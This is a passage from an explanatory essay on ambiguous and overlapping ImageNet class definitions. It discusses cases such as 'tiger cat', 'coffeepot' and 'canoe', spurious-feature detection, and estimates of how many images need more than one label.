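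These methods often give different results. For 46 of the 100 classes in Spurious ImageNet, Singla and Feizi's dataset lists no spurious feature. Some of the disagreement comes from the networks and from how each study chose features to examine, so class definitions can't explain all of it. But in several classes the boundary is hard to draw by any method.

A flag can help identify a flagpole, even though it isn't part of the pole. The labellers marked it as spurious, and BEE's filter lets flags through as unrelated to any class. But WordNet defines a flagpole as a pole on which a flag is raised, and ImageNet-1k has a separate class called "pole". Without a flag, a flagpole can be hard to tell from other poles, even for a person, so it would be unfair to expect a high $r_{\text{object}}$ here. It is still fair to expect a low $r_{\text{cue}}$, because a flag hanging from a window isn't a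 flagpole.

"Kettle" ranks first on BEE's list for "coffeemaker", the name that OpenAI gave the class for use with CLIP. ImageNet calls the class "coffeepot". When Kisel and colleagues changed the name back, the accuracy of OpenCLIP, an open-source version of CLIP, rose from 48% to 84% on that class, so many of the photographs probably show pots. A kettle isn't a coffeepot, but it has a similar spout, handle and lid. A classifier that confuses the two is responding to features of the coffeepot itself, although BEE counts "kettle" as a class-neutral concept.

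With "tiger cat", the photographs themselves contradict the definition. WordNet describes a cat with a striped coat, but it also has another entry called "tiger cat" for a wild cat of Central and South America. Kisel and colleagues used OpenCLIP to classify the training photographs in the class:

| OpenCLIP's answer | Share of the "tiger cat" training photographs |
|---|---|
| Tabby | 57.2% |
| Tiger | 23.8% |
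| Tiger cat | 6.9% |
| Another class | 12.1% |

They trust the estimate for tigers because OpenCLIP recognised 99.2% of the photographs in the actual tiger class. If nearly a quarter of the "tiger cat" photographs show tigers, a classifier that labels a tiger "tiger cat" has learned the class as it is labelled, rather than mistaking something that often appears with the object for the object itself. Its answer fits the dataset's use of the label, although it is wrong by WordNet's definition.

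The "canoe" class is a similar case. Its training photographs mostly show canoes but include many kayaks, and Kisel and colleagues found that its validation photographs show only kayaks. ImageNet-1k has no class for kayaks or firefighters. But a kayak is at least similar to a canoe, so extending "canoe" to cover kayaks is a much smaller step than extending "fire engine" to cover people.

### Classes that overlap and pictures that need several labels

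Some classes can't have separate definitions because one includes the other. "Tusker" means an animal with tusks, so Peychev and colleagues accept it as a correct answer for an African elephant. A meerkat is a kind of mongoose, and both are classes. In *Bugs in the Data* (2022), experts found that 11.9% of ImageNet's wildlife classes overlapped and 11.5% were unclear. Kisel and colleagues identified 151 problem classes of all kinds. OpenCLIP's validation accuracy was 73.5% on those classes and 86.6% on the rest.

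Some other classes name parts of objects that have their own class. Nearly every photograph of a sports car shows a car wheel, which is a separate class. If the photograph's only label is "sports car", training lowers the classifier's "car wheel" score for that image, even though it shows wheels. The classifier can fit both sets of labels only by learning something about framing, for instance that "car wheel" means a close-up of a wheel. Dictionary definitions of a wheel don't include framing.

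How often this matters depends on how people count. Estimates of the share of validation photographs that need more than one label include:

| Source | Share with several labels |
|---|---|
| *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024) | About 16% |
| Volkov and colleagues | 33.3% |
| *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026), 625 selected classes | About 40% |

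Volkov and colleagues say their figure is higher than those of earlier relabelling projects because they first labelled every object they could find. By any of these estimates, thousands of photographs have more than one correct label.

Wrong labels can therefore make it look as if a classifier has failed to learn a class. ImageNet-Hard, a collection of pictures that classifiers got wrong, contains many such cases. *Hard or Mislabeled?* checked the collection's ImageNet pictures against an earlier relabelling project, in which people had rejected every proposed class for 39% of them, compared with 6% of the whole validation set. The peafowl experiment avoids this problem because Păduraru and colleagues chose what the pictures would show and then checked them.

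To deal with unclear classes, Volkov and colleagues had annotators study the photographs before writing a working definition of each class. For example, WordNet's definition of "ear, spike, capitulum" refers to spikes of grain, but most of the photographs show corn, so the annotators had to resolve the difference before labelling. They preferred renaming a class to discarding its photographs. The resulting definitions fit the photographs, but Volkov and colleagues warn that they may not fit the training set, which the annotators didn't relabel.

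Even this approach is unlikely to make firefighters count as a fire engine. If every photograph in the class showed a truck and its crew, an annotator might define the class as "a fire truck with firefighters". That definition would be too narrow, but it would still require a truck. Firefighters alone would fit only if a substantial share of the class's photographs showed them without a truck, as seems to have happened with tigers in "tiger cat". A reader could check this by looking through the roughly 1,300 training photographs labelled "fire engine".
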